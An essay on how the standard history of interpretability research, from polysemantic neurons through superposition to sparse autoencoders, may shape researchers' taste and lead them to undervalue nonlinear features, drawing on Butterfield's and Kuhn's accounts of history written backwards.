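# How histories of steady progress shape research taste in interpretability

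## Research taste, histories of progress, and features as directions

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain what neural networks represent and how they compute. Neural networks are the systems behind today's language models and image recognisers. Their designers choose the architecture and training data, but training sets the millions or billions of internal numbers that produce the output. Nobody knows in advance what those numbers will come to stand for, so researchers have to work it out by studying the trained network.

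The field's best-known history has three stages. Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons and found that many neurons respond to unrelated things. They then began treating concepts as directions that run across many neurons, and more recently they have built dictionaries that list millions of these directions. Newcomers learn this history from reading lists, courses and introductory essays, which present each stage as solving a problem left by the one before. Some results fit this history badly, especially findings that networks store certain concepts along curves or surfaces rather than single lines. Whether the history leads researchers to undervalue such results depends partly on how networks work and partly on how people learn to judge research.

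### Taste as a research skill

Research taste is a researcher's judgement, made before the results are in, of which questions, methods and findings are worth pursuing. Chris Olah, whose papers with colleagues supply much of the account of progress, describes taste in the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad* as the ability to pick good problems and good ways to approach them. He distinguishes it from technique, the skill of training models and writing code, and thinks taste is probably harder to develop.

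People who train newcomers to interpretability often use "taste" more broadly, to cover every judgement call in a project that has no obvious right answer, such as which odd results to pursue and which to dismiss as noise, whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations, and when to abandon a line of work. Taste in this sense is mostly learned, and slowly. A researcher can get the result of an experiment within hours but may wait months to find out whether the project was a good idea, and few people finish enough projects to learn from their own record alone. So they also learn from what excites their mentors and from papers that worked, though those papers leave out most of what failed.

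Researchers have started trying to measure taste, largely because AI developers want to know whether their systems have any. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests only the experimental part. Each participant, human or model, gets a fixed machine learning problem and up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Participants only describe experiments. The same separate AI coder writes the code, runs it and reports the results for everyone, so that programming skill does not affect the comparison. The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best human expert on a task needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of two. Against the best attempts of 24 recruited experts, the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with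 a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort the final submissions by novelty. It classified 72% of the human experts' submissions as combining published components, 20% as following an existing recipe and 8% as altering a component. It found no structural part that was new to the literature in any of these submissions, or in the 540 model submissions in the sample. On short projects with a clear score, then, good experimental judgement consists largely of choosing well among known parts, so it matters which parts a researcher knows. Interpretability research seldom has such a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of their tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

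TasteVal does not cover the choice of problem, which is where a history of the field seems most likely to have an effect. The concurrent *rTaste* (2026) comes closer, since its AI agents choose what to test after reading a given paper. There is some direct evidence on how people judge proposals, and it shows surprisingly little agreement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences held with strong confidence. Agreement rose to 68%. Each researcher was compared only with members of the other pair, so the rise is not just the result of partners persuading each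 other, though removing the less confident judgements explains some of it. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading, and some from real differences over which techniques would work. Any shared taste that safety researchers get from a common canon is therefore weak.

### Histories written backwards

The standard name for a misleadingly tidy history is "Whig history". The Whigs were an English political party whose sympathisers told the nation's past as a long advance towards the liberty of their own day, which Protestants and Whigs had promoted and Catholics and Tories had obstructed. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, the historian Herbert Butterfield (1931) treated their work as the prime example of a general fault, that of writing history as "the ratification if not the glorification of the present".

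Whig history goes wrong through abridgement. Anyone who covers centuries in one volume has to leave things out, and the Whig historian leaves out whatever has no bearing on the present. This seemingly sensible rule removes the material that would complicate the story. Butterfield's example is a line from Martin Luther through generations of Whigs to modern liberty. Every point on the line may be a real event, but the historian chose the points for their resemblance to the present, then forgot having done so and mistook the line for a chain of causes. A historian who asks whom to thank for religious liberty will find benefactors, but asking why people in the sixteenth century persecuted each other so readily may show that liberty resulted from a conflict in which neither side wanted it.

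Measures of research judgement can easily have the same circularity. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that most tests look back, either by having the judge rank finished papers or by rewarding ideas that resemble papers that later had high impact. Someone who backed a sound line of work that everyone else then neglected would do badly on the second kind of test.

Butterfield wrote about religion and politics, but historians of science now use his term "Whiggish" for the habit of imposing modern categories on people who lacked them. Jardine (2003) began by puzzling over this, because Butterfield's main concerns seemed far from theirs. Thomas Kuhn made the fuller argument for the sciences.

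Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), held that a mature science works most of the time within a paradigm, a body of shared theory, methods and model solutions that fixes what counts as a problem and as a solution. Scientists inside a paradigm solve puzzles and take the paradigm for granted. An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations they learned from it. One of Kuhn's cases shows how a standard test can hide an anomaly. Chemists of the 1770s measured the "goodness" of air by shaking two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring the gas left over. Ordinary air left one volume, and they expected any other gas to leave more. When Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested oxygen this way, about one volume remained, and both took the gas for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide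 and found that almost nothing remained.

Ordinary work resolves most anomalies. A few persist and bring on a crisis that ends in a revolution, after which the winning side rewrites the textbooks. The new books mention only the parts of earlier work that contribute to current problems, so past scientists seem to have been working on today's questions all along. Newton credited Galileo with discovering that gravity, as a constant force, makes bodies fall a distance that grows with the square of the time, but Galileo's discussion of falling bodies hardly mentions forces. Chemistry texts trace the concept of an element to Robert Boyle, who was paraphrasing a traditional definition to argue that no such thing exists. John Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he came to his atomic theory, and in all of them he is interested from early on in the problems he later became famous for solving.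 Dalton's case is the most relevant to a young field, because he revised his own past without the help of a textbook writer.

Kuhn did not want scientists to stop doing this. He thought their education was narrow and rigid, but also extremely effective. Students who learn from compact textbooks instead of reading Newton and Faraday in the original are almost perfectly equipped for detailed work inside the paradigm. The rigidity even helps to expose failures, since people who know exactly what to expect notice when it does not happen. It harms individuals who cannot adapt, but a community can change course within a generation as long as someone, usually young or new to the field, proposes an alternative.

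Historians and philosophers have since defended writing history with the present in view, among them Hull (1979), in *In Defense of Presentism*. Chang (2020), in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, goes further and calls it unavoidable, because historians take their questions, concepts and readers from their own time. For Chang, Whig history is the variety of presentism that assumes present science is plainly better than past science, and even that has uses. It motivates students and can correct cruder stories. For example, a plaque on a chapel in Leeds names Priestley as the discoverer of oxygen. Priestley would have denied this, since he believed he had made air free of phlogiston, the supposed principle of combustion, but the plaque reminds passers-by that Lavoisier does not deserve all the credit. An essay in The New York Review of Books also allows present standards, provided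 that writers apply them to past ideas and practices and not to individuals.

Chang objects to what gets left out. Specialists have to take some things for granted and set some questions aside, and each time they settle on one approach, they close off others that might have yielded knowledge. He allows that Whig histories are often not very wrong about the facts, but they repeat what the winners already remember. So critics can't refute the progress account merely by showing that it was written from the standpoint of the present. They have to show that it omits results that mattered and that the omission changes what people do.

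### From a history to a research agenda

For a history to redirect a field, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Whoever tells the history selects some results and drops others.
2. Learners take the selected results as models of good work.
3. Their taste shifts towards questions and methods that resemble those models.
4. Enough of them choose projects accordingly that the field's agenda follows.

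In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn described how models of good work could turn into taste. Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not solve the problems at the end. They make progress when they see that a new problem is like one they have already solved. Research can proceed the same way. Galileo learned to see a ball on an incline as a kind of pendulum, Christiaan Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a set of Galileo's simple ones, and Daniel Bernoulli found the speed of water leaving a tank by modeling the flow on Huygens's pendulum. Kuhn called such shared solutions exemplars. A novice learns from them the group's sense of which problems are alike, which no written rule fully captures. By analogy, a researcher whose exemplars all consist of finding a direction for a concept may come to see the next problem as another search for a direction.

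Kuhn's own work suggests two limits to the analogy. He was describing sciences taught from textbooks, which he contrasted with fields such as history and philosophy, where students read original works and so keep meeting rival solutions. Newcomers to interpretability read many original papers, which should protect them from a one-sided view of the field unless the people who compile reading lists choose papers from only one side. Kuhn also observed that scientists who share values still apply them differently, and he thought this useful because it spreads a community's risks. Research would halt if everyone treated every anomaly as a crisis, but there would be few or no revolutions if nobody did. The low initial agreement that Baig and colleagues recorded may partly reflect these differences. A widely taught history would then do its damage by reducing them, and the average researcher's judgement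 could remain sound.

A harder problem is that the research agenda may shape the history. Researchers may study directions because directions keep giving results, and introductions may describe directions because researchers study them. The two would then match closely even if the history had no influence, so a match is weak evidence that the history shaped the agenda. Better evidence would show that the history came before the shift in projects, or that similarly skilled researchers who had learned different histories judged the same anomaly differently. The omissions also have an innocent explanation, since a short list leaves out nearly everything and some neglected results deserve to be left out.

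### Activations, directions, probes and steering

Judging whether a neglected result deserved neglect takes some geometry. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer consists of neurons, units that compute one number each. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is an activation. Three numbers fix a point in ordinary space, and researchers extend the picture to a layer of any size by treating each activation as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension per neuron. Layers in large models have thousands of neurons, but three will do. Suppose that an invented layer produces these activations for four words:

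| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| cats | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | −4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| dogs | −1 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

No single neuron shows whether a word is plural. Neuron 1 goes up when a word becomes plural, but it is still higher for "cat" than for "dogs". Neuron 3 also goes up, but it is higher for "dog" than for "cats". Neuron 2 differs only between the two animals. The weighted sum in the last column separates the two groups, with 0 for the singulars and 5 for the plurals. Its weights, (0.6, 0, 0.8), define a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far a point lies along that direction. Making either word plural adds (3, 0, 4) to its activation, which is a step of five units in that direction.

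Plurality is a feature in this example, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers dispute the exact definition of a feature, and some of the disagreement over the progress account depends on that definition. In practice, researchers don't know the weights beforehand, so they collect activations for many words, label each word singular or plural, and fit the weights and cut-off that best predict the labels. The fitted model is called a linear probe. Here, fitting could produce the weights above and a cut-off of 2.5. If the probe also predicts well on words that were not used to fit it, the activations carry information about plurality, but the network may not use it.

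Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a vector to an activation while the model is running and watches the output. Adding (3, 0, 4) to the activation for "cat" gives (7, 1, 1), the activation for "cats". If the model now continues with "are" where it would have written "is", the later layers evidently respond to that direction. In real models, the added vector usually shifts other features too, and a large enough one pushes the activation into regions that didn't occur in training, where the output can become incoherent.

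The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions, as this layer does with plurality. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, while the weak form covers only some. The dictionaries in the progress account also rely on the ideas of superposition and the sparse autoencoder. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to pick out the many directions that represent these features.

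A linear probe, like the test for the goodness of air, rests on an assumption about what there is to find. Suppose that the same layer marked verbs by a value of neuron 2 close to either 0 or 3, and all other words by values in between, while neurons 1 and 3 carried no information about verbs. Any weighted sum with a single cut-off would then misclassify some words. A researcher who used only linear probes would get a poor score and might conclude that the layer does not represent verbs, even though a probe that measured the distance of neuron 2 from 1.5 would find them. But a probe with enough flexibility can compute a property from other information in the activations, and its success is then poor evidence that the network had represented the property. Keeping to weighted sums guards against that error, so researchers have a reason to prefer linear tools regardless of any history of the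 field.

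## The case that interpretability has advanced step by step

Olah and colleagues at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic, wrote the main papers behind the progress account. Experiments can test the papers' claims about neural networks, such as the claim that a layer can store more features than it has neurons. The account also includes a claim about the field, that researchers identified the main obstacle to understanding networks and then largely removed it. Someone could accept every experimental result and still doubt this claim, because it depends on which obstacle mattered most.

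### Features, circuits and the cat-and-car neuron

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, observed that most interpretability work tried to give a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed going through the network neuron by neuron instead. They worked mostly on InceptionV1, an image recogniser, and made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
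2. Weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another, connect features into circuits that researchers can study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and tasks.

They called these claims speculative and meant them partly as "normative claims about how it's useful to understand them". So from the beginning, the account included advice on what to study.

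Their most thorough evidence concerns curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. When they adjusted an image to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, the result showed curves. Photographs that strongly excited the neuron contained curves at the expected angle. As they rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle took over. They could also work out a method for detecting curves from the weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow that method, the hand-built detectors behaved much like the originals.

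This is strong evidence that the neurons detect curves, but it doesn't show how many features there are. The angle of a curve varies continuously around a circle, so one could describe all the detectors together as a single two-dimensional feature. Olah and colleagues counted each detector as a separate feature, in line with their glossary, which defines a feature as a function that gives one number for each input. Their only evidence for the third claim, which they called anecdotal, was that a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, had turned up in several image recognisers.

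Other neurons were harder to explain. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so it isn't detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major challenge for studying circuits. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can examine individually.

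Olah and colleagues found a clue to the cause elsewhere in the same network. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from everything else, the mixing was not a failure to tell cars from dogs. They proposed that this mixing, which they named superposition, saves neurons, and that later layers can still recover both features as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

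### The microscope as a precedent

Olah and colleagues also argued from history, comparing their work to moments when a new instrument let scientists see in finer detail, as when microscopes revealed cells. They modelled their three claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a separate entity and a building block. Olah and colleagues called his third claim, that cells form somewhat as crystals do, "horribly wrong". They mentioned this error, which a Whig historian would have left out, to show that stating a bold claim can be worthwhile even if it turns out to be false.

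"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argued that interpretability did not yet have a paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, because researchers disagreed about what to study, how to study it and how to judge the results. As a remedy, it proposed studying networks as biologists study organisms and making claims about small circuits that an experiment could refute.

The essay ends with reassurance for researchers who worry that their work looks too qualitative. It says that microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, which contained the first picture of a cell.

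Histories of microscopy broadly support the fifty-year gap. According to *New History of Optical Microscopy* (1968), Galileo had a compound microscope by 1610, examined an insect with it and soon lost interest. *From Animaculum to single molecules* dates the microscope's birth as a scientific instrument to Hooke, whose book appeared in 1665, and Antoni van Leeuwenhoek. *The unseen world* notes that Hooke's book most likely inspired Leeuwenhoek to begin. But people did use microscopes before Hooke's book. *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy* describes how Federico Cesi and Francesco Stelluti studied a bee and a beetle with an instrument that Galileo built in the mid-1620s. No microscopes survive from before the 1660s, so it is hard to judge how good the early ones were. For this and other reasons, a 2026 conference paper, *The Seventeenth-Century Microscope and Observation Practices*,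 rejects the traditional story that increasing optical power drove the microscope's development.

The bigger omission is what happened after Hooke. Catherine Wilson, a philosopher who wrote a book on early microscopy, told Hanß in *A New Visible World* that the microscope did not immediately help anyone understand health and disease. To many people it seemed to offer only what the philosopher George Berkeley called "the empty amusement of seeing". The cells in Hooke's picture were pores in cork, and no true cell theory existed in the seventeenth century, as Zacharias (2022) points out. Schwann published his claims 174 years after *Micrographia*, a wait more than three times as long as the one before the book.

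Publications can also be a poor guide to whether a tool was neglected. In the late eighteenth century, some groups, such as the French clinicians, saw little need for microscopes. But Foland (2014) found in *The Body through the Lens* that lesser-known practitioners kept using them for diagnosis, although the medical literature of the time hardly shows it.

Hooke's discovery of cells is still a good example of a qualitative finding that changed a science. But Olah and colleagues took all their examples from instruments that succeeded, and researchers whose striking pictures were leading nowhere could have found Hooke's example just as reassuring.

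In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn describe heuristics for research taste in qualitative work, and they use Hooke's cells to illustrate the main one, which they call the signal of structure. According to this heuristic, if a pattern is too detailed to have come from chance or the instrument, researchers should believe that it reflects something real, even before they can explain it. The heuristic applies as much to an unexpected circle in a plot of activations as it does to directions. Olah and Jermyn also write that even the usefulness of thinking about models in terms of features is up for debate.

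### Three features in two dimensions

The car and the dogs suggested that networks use superposition, but only as a guess about one circuit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show it directly. In a linear representation, as they define it, the activation is the sum of the directions W of all active features, each multiplied by that feature's strength x:

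activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

A later layer can read each feature's strength with a weighted sum along its direction, as in the plural example. These sums give every strength exactly if the directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other. A layer with two neurons can have only two such directions.

Suppose it has to store three features. The most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart, at W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The readings then depend on how many features are active at once. Many networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after each weighted sum. The last column shows the effect of the ReLU.

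| Features active at strength 1 | Activation | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, each of the other two features has a reading of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and here the ReLU removes it. When two features are fully active, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both appear at half strength. If feature 2 were active at only half strength beside a full-strength feature 1, its reading would be zero. When all three are fully active, their directions cancel, and the layer represents this input the same way as one with no active features.

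The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Suppose each feature is fully on with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise off. The layer could instead give two features a neuron each and always output the average value for the third, with an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle makes errors only when two or more features are on at once, and its expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature is on 5% of the time, the error is 0.0475 with separate neurons and 0.0039 with the triangle, about a twelfth as much. If each is on half the time, the triangle has more than twice the error of separate neurons. The errors are equal at p = 1/3.

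Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress randomly generated feature strengths into fewer dimensions and then rebuild them, letting training choose the direction for each feature. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the list of feature strengths, the columns of W are the directions, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Without the ReLU, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions, but it stored more when the ReLU was included and the features were sparse. The directions often formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

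The team suspected that these shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model, and later work supports this. In a review of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that another training objective favours one large block of overlapping directions, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes. It also reports that correlated features can produce clusters and cycles. The finding that networks can use superposition is much better established than any particular geometry.

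The experiment could not show that features in real networks are directions. It defined each feature as a single number, which the network's first step multiplied by a fixed column of W, so every stored feature had to have a direction. Elhage and colleagues argued for the linear representation hypothesis on other grounds, including word analogies such as king − man + woman = queen and the fact that most of a network's computation consists of linear operations. They accepted that nonlinear representations are possible but thought them generally inefficient. They also wrote that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

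The experiment also did not show that superposition explains every polysemantic neuron. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores just two features, at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the layer has a dimension for each feature and so no superposition. Nonlinear representations can also make neurons polysemantic.

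### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If a layer uses superposition, researchers have to recover the directions from the activations alone. Elhage and colleagues had suggested either training networks without superposition or finding the directions in an ordinary network after training. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, spent a significant amount of time on the first approach before giving it up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, some neurons stayed polysemantic.

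They explain why using a network with a single on-off neuron. Four equally likely contexts, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next word, and training reduces a loss that measures how poor the predictions are. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

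So they turned to recovering the directions afterwards, with a sparse autoencoder. Training one takes five steps:

1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activation x at one layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. For each entry i in the dictionary, take a weighted sum of the activation, add a constant and apply a ReLU. The result, fᵢ, is the strength of that entry.
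3. Rebuild the activation by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Calculate the loss, which is the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …), on the total strength of the entries.
5. Adjust the autoencoder's weights, directions and constants slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with more activations.

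The penalty makes the solution sparse, as the three-spoked wheel shows. The wheel's three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths does not change the rebuilt activation. Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 rebuild the activation (1, 0) perfectly, and so do strengths of 2, 1 and 1, so without the penalty, training would not favor either set. With the penalty, training favors the first set, which has only one active feature, because its total strength is 1 rather than 4.

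Training could reduce the penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. To prevent this, researchers either fix the directions' lengths or multiply each strength by its direction's length when calculating the penalty. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how active a feature is. With λ = 0.2, for example, the best strength for the activation (1, 0) is 0.9, because raising it to 1 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error.

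Researchers choose λ and the size of the dictionary. They also have to work out what each entry means, since the autoencoder receives only lists of numbers. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score to measure how good a dictionary was but did not find a satisfactory one, so they relied on several signs, including whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

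Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer language model. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations of its 512 neurons and looked most closely at a dictionary with 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which its strength is above 5. When they removed the feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. This is a useful check because the autoencoder had no information about the model's predictions.

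The feature would have been almost impossible to find by studying single neurons, since even the neuron that matches it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91).

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature partly because Arabic is easy to recognise automatically, so it does not represent the dictionary as a whole. For a broader test, a human evaluator scored the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which was which, and the features scored much higher, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports. Bricken and colleagues cautioned that linear features are more likely in a one-layer model than in deeper ones, because features in a one-layer model affect the output almost linearly. They also took no position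 on whether networks are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) reached the same method at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also starts from polysemantic neurons and superposition as a possible cause. The similar results are encouraging, but the agreement provides little independent support for starting from superposition, because Bricken and colleagues describe the other group's early reports as a response to *Toy Models of Superposition*.

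It was still unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released two months earlier. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

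Many features were surprisingly abstract. Some responded to the same idea in several languages, and even in images, although the team had trained the autoencoders only on text. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about a thousand examples for a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The team could also use features to steer the model. Anthropic made a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up, and it mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

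The work also has substantial limits. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete and say they lack rigorous ways to check whether it faithfully captures the model's computations.

These results support the linear representation hypothesis, because the directions might not have made sense to people or changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. But the results can't show that all features are directions, because a sparse autoencoder can only return directions. If a feature varied along a curve, the autoencoder would still describe it with a list of directions, perhaps one for each stretch of the curve. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) accepts that some features have more complicated geometry than single directions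 and notes that sparse coding can still pick out their local structure. Templeton and colleagues fairly describe the method as the natural choice for someone who already believes in linear representations and superposition.

### Taking stock of superposition

In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that the field's impact on safety would "rise or fall" on superposition. Progress on superposition could then count as progress for the field. When Anthropic announced the one-layer results in October 2023, it said that the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models was, for the first time, "engineering rather than science". The experiments could not establish this. Anthropic's claim depends on the main scientific questions having been answered, but the paper it was announcing left open whether networks are made of features at all.

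Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest historical account of this progress in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He begins with the neurons for cars and wheels that researchers found in image recognisers between 2014 and 2020. Researchers at Anthropic then discovered that most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of concepts. This mixing, called superposition, "blocked progress for a while", until sparse autoencoders let them find cleaner concepts. They have since moved on to circuits, tracing how a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Amodei warns that he cannot do justice to the full story and that his time at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view of it.

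Even with that warning, his version is tidier than the papers. He uses the word superposition for the jumble, which merges the observation with one explanation of it. He does not mention the failed attempt to train networks without superposition. He says the team found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is roughly the size of the largest dictionary, but only about 12 or 13 million of its entries were in use. None of these is a serious mistake in a few paragraphs for general readers, but each makes the progress look more direct or the result more complete, an effect Butterfield attributed to abridgement.

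Olah's own assessment is more guarded. In "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he writes that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem, followed perhaps by the difficulty of understanding a large model as a whole, even once researchers had broken it into understandable pieces. He now sees very significant progress on superposition and lists five further hurdles. He is optimistic partly because researchers can work on these in parallel, whereas superposition often made it hard to study later problems.

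This ranking is a judgement about the field, but it depends on the assumption that features in networks are directions. Otherwise superposition, as these papers define it, could not be the main obstacle. Researchers who doubted this assumption could agree that sparse autoencoders find many interpretable directions and still think the most important question was unanswered.

Superposition causes some of the remaining hurdles, and finding the directions does not remove them. When features overlap, as the three in the triangle do, the weights can appear to connect two features even though the connection has no useful function. Researchers call such weights interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider them a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the model more broadly.

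Another problem is how much the dictionaries miss. In the same July 2024 updates, Olah notes that a dictionary with 13 million features contained features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections. He estimates that at least a hundred times as many features remain to be found, and that many may be too rare for current methods ever to detect. He compares the method to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first, and the missing features to dark matter. The comparison suggests that the missing features are like the known ones but harder to detect, and it doesn't obviously account for features with a different shape. Olah discusses those in a separate note in the updates, where he reconsiders what a linear representation should mean.

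## Other histories of the same field

Researchers who accept most of the experiments behind the account of steady progress still disagree about when the history starts, who deserves credit and which results remain unexplained. Much of the disagreement is about "mechanistic interpretability", a name Olah coined in 2020 for the part of the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal workings.

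### Two waves and two crises

In 2020, Olah and colleagues presented interpretability as a field without a paradigm. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders for language models, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that it always had one. Sharkey thinks the field inherited almost all its ideas from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Both traditions already held that networks represent things, that a representation can spread over many neurons, and that several representations can add together in the same neurons.

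The methods are similar too. Interpretability researchers often work out what a neuron detects by collecting the inputs that activate it most, which is how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied neurons in the visual system in 1959. Switching off part of a network resembles cooling or burning part of a brain. Even the best-known findings look alike. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial one that responded to Donald Trump.

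Within this inherited paradigm, Sharkey describes smaller ones that he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that deep networks contained any structure a person could understand, so finding some was a contribution in itself. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis. The second wave began in 2022 with the toy models of superposition and continued with sparse autoencoders. Researchers handled some of its anomalies as routine puzzles. When autoencoders turned out to underestimate how active features were, for example, several teams changed the training to correct it. Sharkey lists others that remain unsolved or have only partial solutions:

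- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Researchers have no general way to identify multidimensional features or to tell where one stops and the next starts.
- The theory does not explain why features lie in particular geometric arrangements.
- Small dictionaries miss features, but the features in larger dictionaries can often be broken down further.
- A feature may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, or fail to respond to cases that a more specific feature has absorbed.
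- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or several attention heads, the units that move information between words. The proposed answers conflict.
- Attempts to use dictionaries for practical tasks have had mixed results.

In Sharkey's view, a disappointing result of the last kind tipped the field into its second crisis in 2025.

A result such as a circular feature should matter more if the field has a paradigm. If researchers have been trained to expect directions, a circle in activation space is an anomaly and a reason to question what they were taught, whereas without a paradigm it is just another fact to collect.

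Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people still commonly call the field pre-paradigmatic, and they point to several foundational problems that remain open. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" and notes that its researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. Sharkey concedes part of this, calling his own claims "vague and handwavy" and accepting that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning rather than neuroscience could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

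Daniel Tan, another interpretability researcher, suggested in a reply to Sharkey that people simply say the field "lacks good paradigms". Tan judges a paradigm by the evidence for it, how widely it applies and how well later work can build on it. He gives the linear representation hypothesis three out of five for evidence and two for each of the other criteria. His main complaint is that it predicts little in advance. When a search for a direction fails, a researcher can blame the data or the model, or decide that the concept was never one of the network's features, and so never has to treat the failure as an anomaly.

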